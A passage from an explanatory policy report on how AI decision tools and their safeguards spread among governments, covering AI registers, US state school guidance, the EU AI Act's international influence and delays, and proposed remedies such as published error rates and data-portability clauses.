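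A long form doesn't solve this if agencies leave fields blank. The American inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, but agencies filled in only 55% of them on average. Argentina's register had five fields, all complete. Coverage is also incomplete. In 2024, according to Mark and Morison, only 5% of the AI systems that Dutch public bodies reported were in the national register. By mid-2026 the register had 1,507 entries, but Das and Guha could match only nine of them to the 168 Dutch entries in the European collection.

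### Whom American states cited on AI in schools

The best record of who copied whom comes from school guidance, because these documents cite their sources, which procurement records rarely do. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines documents from 35 American states and Puerto Rico. The guidance isn't binding and is mostly about how teachers and students use AI, not how officials decide cases, so it is indirect evidence about safeguards on AI decision tools.

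Memon and colleagues found 61 citations of other states, mostly of a few that published early, such as Oregon, Washington and North Carolina. Fifty-three pointed readers to the other state's work, and only eight took something specific from it, as when Ohio built on Washington's model for student use of AI. California was also early, the second state to publish, but only four others cited it.

States relied much more on shared outside sources. Twenty-eight of the 36 documents cited TeachAI, an initiative that the non-profit Code.org helped to launch, and 29 cited the federal law on student privacy. Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word, while Utah and West Virginia adapted it. States in the same region were no more likely to share sources than states far apart. The topics a state's guidance covered also had almost no relationship to its demographics, budget or politics, unlike the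 state laws that DellaVigna and Kim studied. This may be because education departments, not legislatures, write the guidance.

These findings suggest that a safeguard can spread quickly if somebody writes wording that a busy agency can paste into its own document. Privacy and academic integrity each appeared in 97% of the documents, and existing laws already covered much of what they needed to say about privacy. Only 47% discussed budgets, and half discussed deepfakes.

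But technology companies help to fund Code.org, the template's source, and 86% of the documents presented AI as necessary preparation for work, so the organisations that supply safeguards may also want schools to adopt the technology. Memon helped to write Washington's guidance, one of the most cited documents, though other researchers can check the citation counts. Memon and colleagues leave the causes of diffusion to future research, and a citation alone can't show whether a state learned from Oregon's results or simply respected Oregon.

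### The European AI Act as a model

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, is the most ambitious AI law that other governments could copy. It classifies AI used to assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk and requires human oversight of it. The Act also gives people affected by a high-risk system's decision a right to an explanation of the AI's role.

European officials hoped the EU AI Act would have a "Brussels effect", in which companies follow European rules everywhere or other governments write similar ones. In early forecasts, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) thought both were likely for parts of the law, while Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* forecast a limited effect.

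Latin America has followed the European approach most closely. Peru passed a law in 2023 and updated it in 2025, Brazil has a similar draft, and a bill is before Chile's Congress, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Other regions have copied it much less. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, treats Peru as the exception and finds only Canada and Brazil drafting comparable frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025.

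The Act is also easier to copy than to enforce. CEPA reports that analysts doubt Peru has the oversight capacity to carry out its law. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes wider concern that European rules may not suit countries with different social norms, economies and enforcement capacity. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) concludes that the Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentalist governance, in which governments pursue broad common aims in their own ways and revise their rules as they compare results. If so, the Act is spreading more through learning than through Europe's market power.

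A broader comparison found the same gap between adopting rules and making them binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The study covers rules for general-purpose models, so it doesn't show how well these jurisdictions control their own agencies' use of AI.

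Schwab and colleagues also describe one explanation for the Act's limited reach. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with the GDPR, and then had little reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. With AI, however, a company can sell the same model everywhere and write the Act's extra documentation only for European customers. A benefits office outside Europe might therefore buy the same software as a European one without the risk assessment.

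The European Union has delayed the rules that matter most for AI decision tools. Its obligations for high-risk uses such as benefits decisions were due to apply from August 2026, but will now start in December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products will follow in August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. One reason is that the standards bodies are late with the standards that companies need in order to comply. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

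Some of the 2026 amendments made the rules stricter. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that they banned AI systems that generate nude images of real people. They also cut the grace period for marking AI-generated content from six months to three. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments for changing too little, arguing that the Act overregulates and that the European Union has only gained time. But the delay affects claimants, because agencies can use benefits software for 16 more months before the obligations apply.

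### The turn towards lighter rules

Mark and Morison see a similar change in the United States, the European Union and China. They analysed policy documents from 2020 to early 2025 and found that the United States worried most about falling behind in innovation, the EU about losing public trust, and China about losing social stability. But they also found that since 2024 all three had increasingly favoured innovation over precaution. In the United States, some members of Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, but the final bill left the ban out. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability within days of announcing a €200 billion investment plan. China had already softened the draft of its 2023 rules on generative AI after companies objected.

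This convergence isn't proof of diffusion. Mark and Morison suggest several likely causes, including economic competition, national security and renewed enthusiasm for the technology, but don't test which was responsible. *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025), from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, makes the stronger claim that rivalry over technology has reversed Europe's influence. Rivalry is plausibly part of the explanation, but late technical standards would have caused problems for the European Union even without American or Chinese competition.

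### Why tools have the advantage

A company that sells a fraud-detection system can pay people to visit councils, write case studies and offer discounts. A right of appeal has no vendor to promote it this way. Non-profits and public bodies do promote safeguards, and TeachAI shows that a free template can spread widely, but few of these groups earn more money when another city adopts a safeguard.

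The costs of a safeguard are also easier to see than its benefits. Suppose a fraud system would save a city $2 million a year. An impact assessment would cost $100,000 and delay the launch by three months, forgoing another $500,000 in savings. It has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cause $8 million in losses. On average the assessment prevents $800,000 in losses for $600,000, so it is worth doing. But if half the losses would fall on claimants who never sue, the city would save only $400,000 on average, and its budget office would see the assessment as a waste.

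A government that feels it is in an AI race has another reason to skip the assessment. Talk of winning that race can weaken safeguards even in places like a benefits office, where keeping them would not put the country at a competitive disadvantage.

A public scandal can give a government more reason to adopt safeguards by making the harm visible and expensive. But those safeguards come too late for the people already harmed, and governments elsewhere may not feel the same pressure.

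### Remedies for each cause

Governments could learn more from one another if they published the results of their AI systems. They have tried registers of these systems, but most leave out the results. Registers would be more useful if they included error rates, successful appeals and the share of decisions that staff reverse. These figures would also help show whether people are losing influence. Small towns that can't test software alone could test it together, as the Open Government Partnership suggests. The Partnership says early research shows benefits from transparency and public participation, but more research is needed on which measures work best.

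Agreements can help where rivalry drives adoption, as the Swiss finance ministers' meetings seem to have done for tax. The nearest equivalent for AI is a 2024 Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven countries outside the Council helped negotiate it, none of them African. The treaty excludes national defence and lets governments exempt national security work, so it does least in the areas where rivalry is strongest. It is unclear whether it has changed what any agency does. A narrower agreement, such as a promise between neighbouring states to keep human review of benefit refusals, might be easier to check.

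Governments that adopt AI for status might respond to a ranking that rewards accountability. The Global Index on Responsible AI is designed to assess the quality of oversight, but its effect on governments is unclear. Countries could climb the World Bank's business ranking by changing rules on paper, so an accountability ranking should give few points for publishing a charter and many for evidence that claimants can get wrong decisions corrected.

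Funders and central governments can require safeguards as easily as they can require tools. Canada's directive binds federal agencies, and the American order of April 2025 sets minimum safeguards as well as promoting AI. In Jordan, the World Bank linked loan payments to the use of a revised targeting formula. It could also link payments to publishing the formula's weights or measuring how many poor families the formula wrongly rejects. It is unclear how often lenders set such conditions. A borrower might comply only on paper, so the lender would need to check the results independently.

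Supplier concentration and centralisation need different remedies, because a government can choose its software for good reasons and still become unable to switch suppliers. A portability clause requires the supplier to hand over case records in a format that rivals can use. In the earlier example of lock-in, switching would cost a city $900,000 and save only $800,000. If portable records cut the cost of converting data from $300,000 to $100,000, switching would cost $700,000 and leave the city $100,000 better off.

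In a yearly exit test, the city moves a sample of cases to another system to check whether the clause works. The city also needs to keep some experienced staff, because neither the clause nor the test helps much if nobody there understands the work any more. An office with 40 claims examiners could keep eight and give them a random fifth of the claims. It would have to pay their salaries, but it could compare their error rate with the software's, and they could train replacements.
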